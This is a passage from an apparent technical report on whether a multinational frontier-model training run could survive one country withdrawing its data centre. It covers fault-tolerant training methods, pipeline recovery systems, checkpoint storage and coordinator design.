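| As with 150,000 chips | 70.1 | 58.5 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| As with 1.2 million chips | 69.7 | 59.4 | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The differences are less than a point and follow no pattern, so the failures seem to have done no harm. The team then gave three of the models the same brief further training. Of the two models trained with eight learners, the one trained with failures scored 28.7 on a set of school mathematics problems and the other scored 35.4. This gap may well be chance, since the lockstep model trained without failures scored only 23.8, and the two eight-learner models were within a point of each other on tests of knowledge, languages and coding.

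The four-site project would have only four learners, so each departure would remove a larger share of the run. Google tried four learners with a smaller model of 2 billion weights. The average text score was 55.9 without failures, 55.0 with the failures of 1.2 million chips and 54.5 with those of 2.4 million. With eight learners, the corresponding scores were 54.4, 55.4 and 54.6. Failures may slightly lower the score with four learners, but the drop is hardly larger than the random variation between runs.

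### Would it work if a learner left for good?

All these failures were temporary. A broken slice returned after a random delay, and it was usually only part of a learner. Douillard reports that training also continued after entire learners were lost, though these came back too. But D's government might keep its site off until the run ends.

The closest of Google's 2026 tests simulated data centres that have spare chips at night. Four learners trained a model with 2 billion weights from start to finish. Extra learners repeatedly joined and left, so the total alternated between 4 and either 5, 6, 8 or 16. Whenever the largest group left, the run went from 16 learners to 4, losing three-quarters of its chips, compared with a quarter in D's case.

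Google gave every run the same total computing. With four learners throughout, the average text score was 60.6 and the image score was 46.2. When extra learners came and went, the average text scores ranged from 60.7 to 61.3 and the image scores from 45.2 to 47.2. The run that switched between 4 and 16 learners also took only 62% as long as the steady run. These are good results for A, B and C, although the extra learners always came back the next "night" and the original four never left.

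In the original 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues started a run with eight groups of chips, cut it to four halfway through and left it there. The resulting model was about as good as one from a run that grew from four groups to eight, which used the same total amount of computing. A gradual decline from eight groups to one also gave about the same result as growth from one to eight. Model quality depended on the total amount of computing and hardly at all on its timing.

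If the same holds for large models, the run loses the computing that D would have supplied, and A, B and C can make up for it by training longer. The main reason for doubt is that the largest model in the 2023 paper had only 400 million weights. The groups in that paper also trained on random samples from one collection of text, so those that left took no distinctive data with them, whereas a country that contributed text in its own language would take that text with it.

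### Runs whose participants come and go

In training runs over the ordinary internet, participants can leave without notice and may never return. These runs are much smaller than Google's or Meta's, but participants do leave during them.

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these runs to reach 10 billion weights. It lasted 42 days and used DiLoCo with rounds of 100 steps, or about 38 minutes. Thirty organisations and individuals contributed machines in five countries, and up to 14 machines, each with eight H100s, took part at once. Each machine sent a signal every two seconds. If no signal came from a machine for six seconds, the software removed it from the list of participants. If a machine vanished during an exchange, the others repeated the exchange without it. A departing machine could also send a message, which the developers called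 a "deathrattle", so that the others did not have to wait the six seconds.

Occasional departures did not disrupt INTELLECT-1's training. But when 4 of its 12 machines disappeared at once, training became less stable and the team went back to a checkpoint. This is the most worrying result for the four-site project, because a third of the machines is not much more than D's quarter. INTELLECT-1 used plain averaging, so by Google's reasoning the average change would have become about 22% longer when the number of machines fell from 12 to 8, which may have contributed to the instability. The run paused and had to repeat some work, but it finished.

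Prime Intellect, the company behind that run, turned to reinforcement learning next. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a set-up in which most contributors only use the current model to generate attempts at problems, each at their own pace. Separate machines check the attempts and update the weights. When a contributor leaves, the run has fewer attempts to learn from but loses no training state. A country would have much less leverage if its site did only this kind of work.

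The largest model trained over the internet so far seems to be Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips could join. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, then compressed their weight changes heavily and uploaded them to cloud storage. A program scored the uploads and chose up to 20 to average. Because the time limit was fixed, a missing participant could not hold up the round.

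Departures made the run longer but did not stop it. At least 70 participants contributed to the run. On average, 24.4 were active in a round, and the program used the work of 16.9. The organisers kept more participants active than they needed and paid them through a blockchain, so that someone else could quickly fill a gap. When too few people took part for a while, the team held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps, because the run would need more steps to get through its text.

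An international project would have no such queue of replacements. If D withdraws 25,000 chips, A, B and C can't expect an outsider to supply another 25,000, so they would have to accept the longer schedule.

The run with the most departures was Pluralis-8B. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights for 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, with about 15 departures a day. Training speed still held steady at about 170,000 tokens per second, and the loss stayed close to that of a comparison run on a normal cluster. Unlike the other runs, Pluralis-8B divided the model into seven parts and kept copies of each part on several machines.

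In smaller tests with a billion weights, Avraham and colleagues found that training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in an exchange. It recovered fully once the system removed the failing machines from its list. Losing site D would reduce participation to 75%, below the threshold, but a site without power is easy to identify and remove.

### How far these runs are from the frontier

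The computing in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of weights the model uses per token times the number of tokens. By this measure, Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1. The table also includes Consilience, a 2025 run that was open only to approved participants, and Marin, an open research model whose training started in September 2026. The figures for Marin come from Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

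| Run | Weights used per token | Tokens | Computing (INTELLECT-1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 1 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 5 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 8 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 0.4 |
| Marin (2026) | 23 billion of 535 billion | 18 trillion | 41 |

Even Marin, which depends on donated chips, gets about five times as much computing as Covenant-72B, and the leading companies train on a much larger scale. Twenty participants with eight GPUs each provide 160, although some contributed more, while Meta used 98,000 GPUs in its full-scale test. Including cooling and networking, 160 of the participants' GPUs need about a third of a megawatt, whereas Epoch AI lists a single xAI data centre in Memphis at 350 megawatts.

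The models are also behind. Lidin and colleagues measured 67.1% for Covenant-72B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would get with four possible answers per question. Covenant-72B did well for a model trained on about half as much text as Meta's, but it came out nearly three years later.

A participant in Covenant-72B controlled about a twentieth of the computing, so its exit was a much smaller shock than D's would be, which weakens the evidence on departures. The evidence is stronger in another respect, because these small runs had slow and unreliable connections and their organisers had no authority over the participants. Sites A, B and C would have dedicated links, professional staff and common management, all of which should make it easier to carry on without D.

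## What if the departing site held a part of the model that no other site has?

In the runs described so far, A, B and C still have a complete copy of the model after D leaves. But if the project divides the layers among the four countries, D holds layers 61 to 80 and may be the only site that does. Withdrawal comes closest to halting the run under this layout. Even then, engineers have found several ways to continue after losing part of a model, including one that needs no copy of the lost layers.

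### Why every step stops

Suppose this pipeline splits each batch of text into 12 small portions, which pass from A to D. Each site sends its results, called activations, to the next. The backward pass runs from D to A. D sends C the gradient of the loss with respect to C's activations, C uses it to calculate its own gradients, and so on back to A.

If each portion keeps a site busy for one unit of time, forward and backward pass together, then

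time per step = stages + portions − 1 = 4 + 12 − 1 = 15 units

Each site works for 12 of these units and is idle for 3, because the last site waits for the first portion to arrive and the first site waits for the last portion to come back. Engineers call these idle periods bubbles, and several recovery methods use them.

Only activations and their gradients pass between the sites. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) point out in *SWARM Parallelism* that splitting a model this way becomes easier as models grow. In their simplified calculation, doubling the width of the layers multiplies the computing by eight but the traffic only by four. They trained a model with a billion weights this way over connections slower than 200 megabits per second.

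When site D loses power, C cannot pass its activations on, so A, B and C cannot train even on their own text. When Aljbab and Barrak killed one GPU in an eight-stage pipeline, training stopped in each of five runs. In a run with replicas, the operator could give the failed GPU's data to the others, but that does not help a pipeline that is missing some of its layers.

### Do the other sites have enough memory?

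To resume, A, B and C have to take over D's layers, so each goes from 25% of the layers to 33%. The training state of a trillion-weight model takes up 12 terabytes, and during a step the chips also have to hold the gradient:

4 bytes (weight) + 4 bytes (gradient) + 8 bytes (two running averages) = 16 bytes per weight

That makes 16 terabytes, which would fit on 200 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A, B and C have 75,000 such chips, with 6,000 terabytes in total.

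The chips also have to store activations until the backward pass. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Oobleck* that training a trillion-weight model takes tens or hundreds of terabytes in total, which is still a small part of 6,000 terabytes.

An operator might have filled each chip's memory nearly to the limit, but the extra layers increase only part of the memory use. *Chameleon* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that the peak memory for activations is proportional to the number of layers a stage holds times the number of portions it has in progress. For site A, that was 20 × 4 = 80 before D left. With three stages it is about 27 × 3, which is almost the same. Only the memory for weights, gradients and running averages grows by a third.

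Memory is therefore seldom the obstacle. A, B and C may lack the 250 billion trained weights in layers 61 to 80 and the running averages that go with them.

### Keeping a spare copy next door

One solution is to give another site a copy in advance. Thorpe, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Bamboo*, developed a system of this kind for cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. It works as follows:

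1. Each machine stores its own layers and those of the next machine in the pipeline.
2. In the forward pass, it also does the next machine's calculations, as far as possible during bubbles.
3. It moves the extra results out of the GPU into ordinary memory, since it needs them only after a failure.
4. If the next machine disappears, it fetches these results, does the missing part of the backward pass and from then on handles both sets of layers.

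In the four-site project, C would have a spare copy of D's layers, so D could not halt the run alone. If C and D left together, both copies would be lost. Machines in the same place tend to disappear together. In a day of records from Amazon's cloud, machines vanished at 127 moments, and at 120 of them, all the machines lost were in a single zone. Thorpe and colleagues therefore designed Bamboo to place neighbouring stages in different zones, which reduces speed by less than 5%.

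Bamboo itself is out of date. It needs 1.5 times as many machines per pipeline, and the duplicated work slows training even when nothing fails. *MeCeFO* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-weight model trained without failures at 12,400 tokens per second with Bamboo and 111,000 with the paper's own system.

A spare copy needs far fewer chips if the other sites only store and update it. D's layers take up 4 terabytes, which would fit on 50 of the 75,000 chips at the other sites. To keep the copy current, D could send its gradient after every step, and the 50 chips would apply the same update as D. At two bytes per weight, the gradient is 500 gigabytes. With 20-second steps, the link would have to carry 200 gigabits per second, a thousandth of the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic.

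The sites could also copy the layers less often. Aljbab and Barrak had each GPU in a pipeline copy its state to a neighbour every 100 steps. Each copy took 5.5 seconds, while 100 steps took 3.3 seconds, so training took about 2.7 times as long as without copying. But their model was tiny, and if steps took 20 seconds, the same delay would add only 0.3% to the training time.

### Using the copies in other pipelines

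A large run usually contains many pipelines that process different text. Since D's layers fit on 50 chips, its 25,000 chips could in theory hold 500 copies of them, each in a different pipeline. If one machine at D breaks, others still have the same layers, but if D's government withdraws the site, the run loses all these copies at once.

*ReCycle* (Gandhi, Skiadopoulos et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with 12 machines that form three pipelines of four stages. The run can continue after losing eight machines if each stage still has one. But if it loses all three machines that hold one stage, it can't continue without a saved copy. D's withdrawal would have this effect if the operator gave each country one stage, even though it would remove only a quarter of the machines.

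The operator can avoid this by giving each country different stages in different pipelines:

| Pipeline | Layers 1–20 | Layers 21–40 | Layers 41–60 | Layers 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |

Each country still has three machines, but now at least two machines outside D hold every stage. D has no veto.

The drawback of this arrangement is that machines with the same layers have to average their gradients after every step, and here they are in different countries. That brings back much of the traffic that dividing the model was supposed to avoid. For this reason, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, expect operators to put all the machines for one stage in the same place. An engineer who wants to save bandwidth would therefore naturally choose the layout that lets any one country halt the run by withdrawing.

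If other machines do have the lost layers, the simplest response is to send them the work. The SWARM system of Ryabinin and colleagues has no fixed pipelines. Its software sends each portion of text to any available machine that holds the next layers, and tries another if that one doesn't respond. Machines can also move from a stage with plenty of machines to one with too few by downloading the new stage's weights and running averages. One surviving machine with D's layers would be enough to supply every machine that moves to its stage. The Pluralis-8B run relied on the same kind of redundancy.

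ReCycle keeps the pipelines fixed and reroutes only the work of missing machines. Suppose one of 12 machines fails, and each pipeline processes six portions of work per step. The two remaining machines with the same layers each take on three extra portions. A naive version of this rerouting lengthens the step by a third, from 27 time slots to 36, although only 8% of the machines were lost.

Gandhi and colleagues eliminated the delay with two changes to the schedule. In the backward pass, a machine calculates both the gradient for its own weights and the gradient that the previous stage is waiting for. ReCycle calculates the second one first and postpones the other until the machine would otherwise be idle, which reduces the step in the example to 29 slots. It also lets each stage update its weights at a different time, so the machines can use idle time at the start of the next step. This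 brings the step back to 27 slots.

D's departure would remove three machines, and there might not be enough idle time for so much extra work. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for simple rerouting, without ReCycle's changes to the schedule:

time per step = stages + portions − 1 + sum over damaged stages of [portions × lost machines / remaining machines]

In the rotated layout, D's departure damages three stages, each of which loses one machine and keeps two:

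before: 4 + 6 − 1 = 9

after: 9 + 3 × (6 × 1/2) = 18

The step takes twice as long, although three-quarters of the machines remain. Better scheduling would recover some of the lost speed, but if the site has left for good, it makes more sense to divide the layers again among the remaining machines.

### Dividing the layers anew

Each of the three pipelines has three machines left. If the operator gives every machine a third of the layers instead of a quarter, each portion takes 4/3 as long at each stage:

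time per step = (3 + 6 − 1) × 4/3 = 10.7

The step takes only 19% longer than before, rather than a third longer, because shorter pipelines have less idle time. With many more portions per step, idle time would hardly matter and the step would take about a third longer.

Oobleck was an early system that could recover from the loss of a machine without restarting from a saved copy. Before training begins, it prepares layouts for pipelines of several sizes. When a machine fails, its pipeline switches to a smaller layout. If no prepared layout is small enough, the pipeline takes a machine from another pipeline or merges with that pipeline. The machines then copy any missing layers from a pipeline that still has them, and the software divides the training text among the pipelines according to their speed.

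Jang and colleagues tested Oobleck on 30 GPUs, removing them one by one until fewer than half remained. When they removed one every ten minutes, Oobleck trained a model with 6.7 billion weights at an average of 3.55 text samples per second, compared with 0.12 for a system that restarted from saved copies. The test is relevant here because the removed GPUs were never returned, just as D's would not be.

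Oobleck guarantees recovery from a chosen number of machine failures, f, if the run has at least f + 1 pipelines. If D withdrew, the run would lose thousands of machines. To protect against a withdrawal, the operator would have to count failures by country instead of by machine and keep a copy of each layer in at least two countries.

Chameleon combines Oobleck's approach with ReCycle's. After a failure, it estimates how fast training would run with rerouting and with a new division of the layers, and how long each change would take. It then chooses the better option. In simulations of nine hours of training with frequent failures, Zhou and colleagues found that Chameleon processed 23% more text than Oobleck and 36% more than ReCycle.

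A new division means moving more than the lost layers, because the boundaries between the sites shift too. In the simplest version of the four-site project, with one stage per country and a spare copy of D's layers outside D, the changes would be

| Site | Old layers | New layers | Layers to fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–20 | 1–27 | 7 |
| B | 21–40 | 28–54 | 14 |
| C | 41–60 | 55–80 | 20 |

Each layer has 12.5 billion weights, which take up 150 gigabytes together with their running averages. The 41 layers total about 6 terabytes, so even a single 200-gigabit-per-second link could carry them in about four minutes. When there are many pipelines, Chameleon compares the possible assignments and picks the one that moves the least data.

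Zhou and colleagues also tested it on real hardware, using 32 of Huawei's Ascend chips to train a 7-billion-weight model. After losing a server with eight chips, the run continued at 74% of its former speed, and the most one could expect from the remaining 24 chips is 75%. The run lost a quarter of its chips, the same share as D's, so the result is encouraging for A, B and C, but a second pipeline still had all the layers that were on the lost server.

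MeCeFO also needs such a copy. A neighbour in the same pipeline takes over the missing machine's layers after fetching their weights and running averages from another pipeline. To cope with twice the work, it takes shortcuts:

- In the backward pass, it skips the attention parts of its layers, which relate words in a text to each other. The other pipelines supply the gradients for these.
- It stores fewer activations and recalculates the rest when it needs them.
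- It calculates some gradients only approximately.

Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on 32 GPUs and simulated a failure every half hour. The run lost 4% of its speed, compared with 28% for Oobleck and 21% for Bamboo. Perplexity rose from 14.92 to 15.16, a small loss of quality. The shortcuts suit failures that last a few hours. If D left for good, a site that took over its layers would have to use the shortcuts until the end of the run, so dividing the layers evenly among A, B and C seems better.

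Even if another site has a copy, the software may not recover by itself. When Aljbab and Barrak killed two GPUs in a pipeline at once, training stopped because the software did not rebuild the connections, even though other GPUs had copies of the lost layers. They ran this test only once or twice. In an international project, engineers could restart the run by hand, so such a defect would only pause the run.

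### Rebuilding lost layers without any copy

If every copy of layers 61 to 80 is at D, A, B and C can still try to make replacements. Blagoev and colleagues developed a method called CheckFree for this situation. It fills the gap with a weighted average of the stages before and after it:

new weights = (g₁ × weights of the stage before + g₂ × weights of the stage after) / (g₁ + g₂)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the squared lengths of the two stages' latest gradients. A stage with a large gradient still has much to learn, so the formula gives it more influence, which lets the new stage take over some of its work. The software then raises the new stage's learning rate by 10% and continues with the current batch. Recovery takes about 30 seconds in total.

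The result is much better than starting from random numbers, though it doesn't match what D had. Each layer in these models adds something to its input instead of replacing it, so information gets through even if one layer works badly. Neighbouring layers also do partly similar work. In a test with a 500-million-weight model, the weighted average gave the best results, followed by a plain average of the two neighbours, a copy of the previous stage, and random weights.

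D holds the last stage, which has only one neighbour and, like the first stage, does specialised work. A second version, CheckFree+, prepares for the loss of either stage during normal training. For half of the portions of text, it swaps the first two stages and the last two, so the text passes through the sites in the order B, A, D, C. C's layers learn to do D's work and become similar to D's. If D leaves, the other sites replace its layers with a copy of C's. The neighbours also keep exact copies of the small components that turn words into numbers at the start and numbers into guesses at the end.

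The project would have to use this version before D leaves, but swapping the stages makes the model learn more slowly even when nothing fails.

The largest test used a model with 1.5 billion weights, whose 24 layers formed six stages. Blagoev and colleagues simulated failures with a probability of 16% per hour and compared perplexity (lower is better) after 30,000 steps.

| Test text | No failures | CheckFree | CheckFree+ |
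|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 16.07 | 17.59 | 17.07 |
| Books | 13.32 | 14.58 | 13.46 |
| Questions and answers | 19.85 | 21.36 | 20.86 |
| Scientific papers | 12.25 | 13.33 | 12.46 |

With CheckFree+, perplexity was 1% to 6% higher than without failures, which is a good result given how often the model lost a stage. At the same failure rate, the 500-million-weight model needed 461 simulated hours to reach its target, long enough for more than 70 failures. D would leave only once, and the model could use the rest of the run to recover.

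The method can also save time. At a 5% failure rate, the 500-million-weight model reached its target in 355 hours with CheckFree+, 420 hours when each stage also did its neighbour's forward calculations, and 558 hours when the run went back to a saved copy after each failure. At 16%, duplicating the forward calculations was faster than CheckFree+.

The method might be able to replace all 20 of D's layers, but the project would have to treat each country's layers as a single block from the start and swap whole blocks during training. In the tests, each stage was already a block of consecutive layers. The smallest model, with 124 million weights, had 12 layers in four stages, so each failure removed a quarter of its layers, the same share that D holds. Blagoev and colleagues also expect that in practice one data centre would hold one stage. But their method fails if two neighbouring stages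 disappear together, because neither then has intact neighbours on both sides. If D had split its 20 layers into four stages of five, its departure would remove four neighbouring stages at once.

The bigger doubt is whether recovery would work at this scale, since a trillion-weight model is almost 700 times larger than the largest one tested. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that large models recover better because their layers overlap more in what they do. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it near this size. D's running averages would also be lost, and the optimizer would have to rebuild them.

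### When D can still halt the run

D has a veto only if it holds every copy of some layers, including spare copies and copies in storage. The copies on working chips could easily all be at D, because keeping all the machines for one stage in one country saves so much traffic. Saved copies are much less likely to all be there, unless the project has deliberately kept them at D.

Even then, the veto holds only if A, B and C can't rebuild the missing layers well enough to continue. They would still have layers 1 to 60, and in the worst case could add 20 layers of random weights and train those. The run would technically continue, but it might need so much extra training that the partners would rather start again or give up. The size of the setback is unknown for a model this large. D's government could threaten its partners with a very expensive setback, but could not be certain that withdrawing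 would halt the run.

The threat also works only if the partners have not backed up the departing site's layers. The weights and running averages for layers 61 to 80 take up 3 terabytes, so any of the other three countries could keep a copy on one ordinary hard drive.

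## Can the other sites restart from a saved copy?

If D held the only in-memory copy of some layers, A, B and C can still continue from a checkpoint if they have one that includes those layers. They may need a checkpoint even if each of them had a complete copy of the model, because in an ordinary lockstep run D's departure soon crashes the training program at the other sites, which clears the chips' memory. Whether the run resumes can therefore depend on where the project stores its checkpoints.

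### What a checkpoint holds

Most developers train in mixed precision, which means that the chips calculate with a rough copy of each weight while the optimizer updates a more exact one. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, add up what a checkpoint then has to contain:

2 bytes (rough weight) + 4 bytes (exact weight) + 8 bytes (two running averages) = 14 bytes per weight

A trillion-weight model therefore needs 14 terabytes. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, assumes 15 terabytes for a model of this size, including 13.2 terabytes of optimizer state.

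A checkpoint also contains the position in the training text. In Meta's FT-HSDP, every replica has its own position, and the software saves all the positions in one small file after each step. The weights and running averages are the same in every replica, so only one replica writes them to storage. Salpekar and colleagues report that this normally happens every 100 steps. With steps of about 20 seconds, the work at risk is at most

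100 × 20 seconds = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

On average, a restart would lose about half of that.

Other developers save at different intervals. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that saves every five minutes. MLCommons suggests saving about 20 checkpoints between expected failures, or one every 1.5 minutes for 100,000 chips.

Developers rarely copy checkpoints off the training machines that often. Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, examined 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs that used storage from his employer, VAST Data. The pattern suggests that developers save frequently to drives inside the training machines and copy only some of these checkpoints to shared storage. One run with roughly 800 billion weights copied a checkpoint to shared storage every 40 minutes. Relying on the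 internal drives is sensible because most failures leave them intact. But if D withdraws, it takes its drives with it, so the other sites have to rely on the less frequent copies.

### Where the copies are

Han and colleagues match three storage places to three kinds of failure:

| Where the copy is | What it survives | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the same machine | a crash of the training program | a breakdown of the machine |
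| Memory of a neighbouring machine | a breakdown of one machine | a power cut to the whole rack |
| Remote storage | a power cut to the whole rack | loss of the storage itself |

They chose a neighbour in the same rack because racks seldom fail and short connections are fast. "Remote" only means outside the training machines, so this storage may be in the same building. Some developers also keep copies in cloud storage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps and uploading completed ones to Amazon's cloud storage in case the cluster's own file system fails.

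ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, instead avoided remote storage because fetching a checkpoint from it is slow and the storage service can break down. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,104 errors in one such service within three months. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, keeps backups in the ordinary memory and on the drives of other training machines.

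Which machine holds the backup matters because ByteRobust often removes several machines at once. When a run hangs and the software can't tell which machine is at fault, it removes the whole pipeline, typically eight machines, although only one or two of them are faulty. A backup inside the same pipeline would be lost with the original. ByteRobust therefore sends each GPU's backup to a GPU outside its pipeline, with which it neither averages gradients nor splits the work of a layer. In an example with 16 GPUs, GPUs 8 and 9 exchange backups with GPUs 2 and 3.

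ByteRobust sends backups when the network would otherwise be idle, so it can save after every step. On 16,384 GPUs, each save held up training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a standard method, and training ran at 99% of its normal speed. Once the system had located a fault, training resumed after an average of 10 seconds for GPU memory errors and 93 seconds for errors in the GPU software. Faults that corrupted the calculations took over an hour. ByteDance used the system for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, which spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

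These recovery times would not apply to D's departure, because ByteRobust replaces lost machines with spares. It keeps four spares for a cluster of 1,024 machines, and in the worst case tested, a failed network switch cut off 32 machines, or 3% of the cluster. But A, B and C could still use ByteRobust's rule for placing backups.

### Applying the rule to countries

*PHOENIX* (2026), which describes another recovery system, puts the rule into a formula. If each "failure domain" (a set of machines that tend to fail together) fails with probability q, and there are k extra copies in separate domains, then

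probability of losing every copy = q^(k+1)

If each country has a 5% chance of leaving during the run, the project has a 5% chance of losing a copy kept in one country. With a second copy in another country, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, provided the countries decide independently. But if C and D are close allies, they may well leave together, so a copy of D's layers would be safer in A or B than in C.

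The failure domains in these designs are pipelines, racks and network switches, because those are what usually break. A design might still protect against a withdrawal by accident. If each country held one block of layers, ByteRobust's rule might place D's backups in another country because the machines there belong to different groups. But if D's layers formed several stages, the rule might place the backups elsewhere in D. To be sure of protection, an operator has to tell the software which country each machine is in.

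Sending saved copies abroad requires no new technology. *AXLearn* (2025), for example, describes Apple training software that can write them to either Amazon's or Google's cloud storage. Runs on volunteers' machines are harder to protect, because any machine may drop out. *Go With The Flow* (2025) says that existing methods assume a stable central machine for storing the copies, and that doing without one is unexplored. An international project has several professional data centres, each of which could store the copies.

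### How long copying takes

The 14 terabytes of a trillion-weight model are 112,000 gigabits. At 5 gigabits per second, the upper end of the range that Douillard reports for Google's test across four regions, one copy takes

112,000 / 5 = 22,400 seconds, or 6.2 hours

At 400 gigabits per second, it takes

112,000 / 400 = 280 seconds, or just under 5 minutes

The faster link is about as fast as the storage developers already use. In the 800-billion-weight run that Lockwood describes, each checkpoint was about 11 terabytes and took 3.6 minutes to reach shared storage, a rate of just over 400 gigabits per second.

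Even the slow link would be fast enough. If it carried only checkpoints, it could send almost four a day. In the worst case, D would leave just before a copy was complete, and the other sites would have to restart from the previous one, which would be 12.4 hours old. That would lose 0.6% of a 90-day run. With the fast link and a save every 33 minutes, the newest foreign copy would never be more than about 38 minutes old.

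If D holds a quarter of the layers, the other sites need only 3.5 terabytes from it, which the slow link can carry in 1.6 hours. Regular copying between countries therefore takes little time compared with the run itself.

### Copies that fit together

In lockstep training, all sites can save after the same step, so their files match. Loosely synchronised sites are at different steps and have messages in transit between them, so files they save independently may be inconsistent.

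Suppose A saves its state after step 10,000. It then trains for ten more steps and sends the result to the coordinator, which merges it and saves its own state. After a restart from these two files, A would be back at step 10,000, but the coordinator's weights would already include A's next ten steps. The project could use an older file from the coordinator, but that might not match B's file. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* warns that the search for a matching set can lead back to the start of the run.

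Google's system avoids this with a version of a method that Chandy and Lamport published in 1985:

1. At regular intervals, the coordinator saves the agreed weights and its own running average. It then carries on as usual.
2. Its next message to each learner contains its step number, which acts as a marker.
3. A learner that receives the marker saves its own weights and running averages. Its next message to the coordinator returns the marker.
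4. Some messages may have left a learner before it saved but reached the coordinator after the coordinator had saved. The coordinator adds these to the snapshot.
5. When all the markers have come back, the snapshot is complete.

After a restart, the coordinator processes the messages from step 4 as if they had just arrived. Otherwise it might wait forever for a message that the learner had already sent. Training can continue during the snapshot.

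D can't return its marker if it has no power. If step 5 strictly required a marker from every learner, the project could never complete another snapshot after D left, and its last usable checkpoint would keep getting older. Google's coordinator therefore leaves failed learners out of the snapshot. If D is back when the run restarts from that snapshot, it rejoins like any other returning learner.

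Each participant saves to its own directory, so the project should make sure the coordinator's directory and at least one learner's exist outside D. With only the coordinator's files, A, B and C would have the agreed weights but would have to rebuild the learners' running averages.

### When a restart fails

A restart is impossible if the only checkpoint is at D and the other sites lost their own state in the crash. More likely, they have an old copy somewhere, so the run is set back rather than halted. *K2-Horizon* reports deleting most old checkpoints to save space but usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. Pre-training the largest model took 450,000 steps, so going back to the last saved checkpoint would have undone at most about 1% of the run, which is equivalent to one day of a 90-day run.

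Encryption can make a saved copy useless to the other sites, however many countries store it. They can't decrypt it without D's help if D alone has the key, or if the project has split the key so that D's part is required.

A restart also fails if too few chips remain, but A, B and C have far more than they need. MLCommons gives 1,024 processes, normally one per chip, as a reasonable minimum for training a trillion-weight model.

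The other sites may have more trouble loading the checkpoint. A large run saves its state in thousands of pieces, and how it is divided depends on how many chips took part. The software has to divide the state again, or reshard it, for the smaller cluster. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system from WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, whose checkpoints work on clusters with different numbers of GPUs. But Wan and colleagues list mistakes in resharding settings among the causes of hung training jobs. Engineers can correct these mistakes, which would pause the run but not halt it. A project could also practise restarting on three sites before it has to.

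WeChat's system tries to save an extra checkpoint when it has to give up its chips to other services. The four-site project could do the same if D announced its withdrawal a few minutes in advance. A government that wanted to do as much damage as possible would therefore cut the power without warning, but if the other sites had recent copies, they would lose only minutes or hours of work.

### A halt can end months later

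If D does halt the run, for instance because the partners can't find enough chips or don't have the key, they can still resume once they solve the problem, as long as a complete checkpoint exists. They can do this even if it takes months, and in a country that was never part of the project. SNIA's *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026), a talk from a storage industry association, lists pausing and resuming among the normal uses of checkpoints, along with further training for new purposes. K2-Horizon's largest model began its next phase of training from the average of four saved copies.

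D could also continue the run alone if it kept a complete copy, though with 25,000 chips it would need about four times as long as all four sites together.

A government that considers the model too dangerous to finish would therefore have to switch off its own site and also get its partners to delete their checkpoints or lock them in a way they cannot undo. It would have trouble checking that they had done so, because a hard drive is easy to hide.

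## Does it matter which site leaves?

Each of the four sites has 25,000 chips, so losing any one of them removes the same amount of computing. But a run also depends on functions that need few or no AI chips and are often hosted in only one place. If D hosts one of these functions, its departure can stop training at the other sites, even though A's departure would only slow it down.

### The coordinator

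In Decoupled DiLoCo, the coordinator runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) instead of AI chips, because merging the sites' results takes only simple arithmetic. Google divides the coordinator into shards, one for each learner. The shards merge a fragment by running an all-reduce among themselves, much as lockstep sites do with their gradients.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* assumes that a shard keeps running when its learner fails and still takes part in the merge, with the learner's influence set to zero. This is sensible when AI chips break, since the shards run on separate CPU machines that are very stable. But an operator may well put each shard in the same data centre as its learner to reduce long-distance traffic. A power cut at D would then stop both, and the shards at A, B and C could not finish the next all-reduce.

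The chips at A, B and C would keep working, because learners never wait for the coordinator. Each site would train alone, and the three models would diverge. The sites would also continue past the planned end of the run, because learners rely on the coordinator's step count to determine when to stop.

A few hours without exchanges would probably do little harm. The original DiLoCo still worked well with 1,000 steps between exchanges, or 5.6 hours at 20 seconds per step. That gives engineers some time for repairs, although the model in those experiments was tiny.

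To repair the coordinator, they would start a replacement shard on CPUs outside D and connect it to the other shards. It may need a copy of the agreed weights and the running average. For the whole trillion-weight model, these take up

4 bytes (agreed weight) + 4 bytes (running average) = 8 bytes per weight, or 8 terabytes

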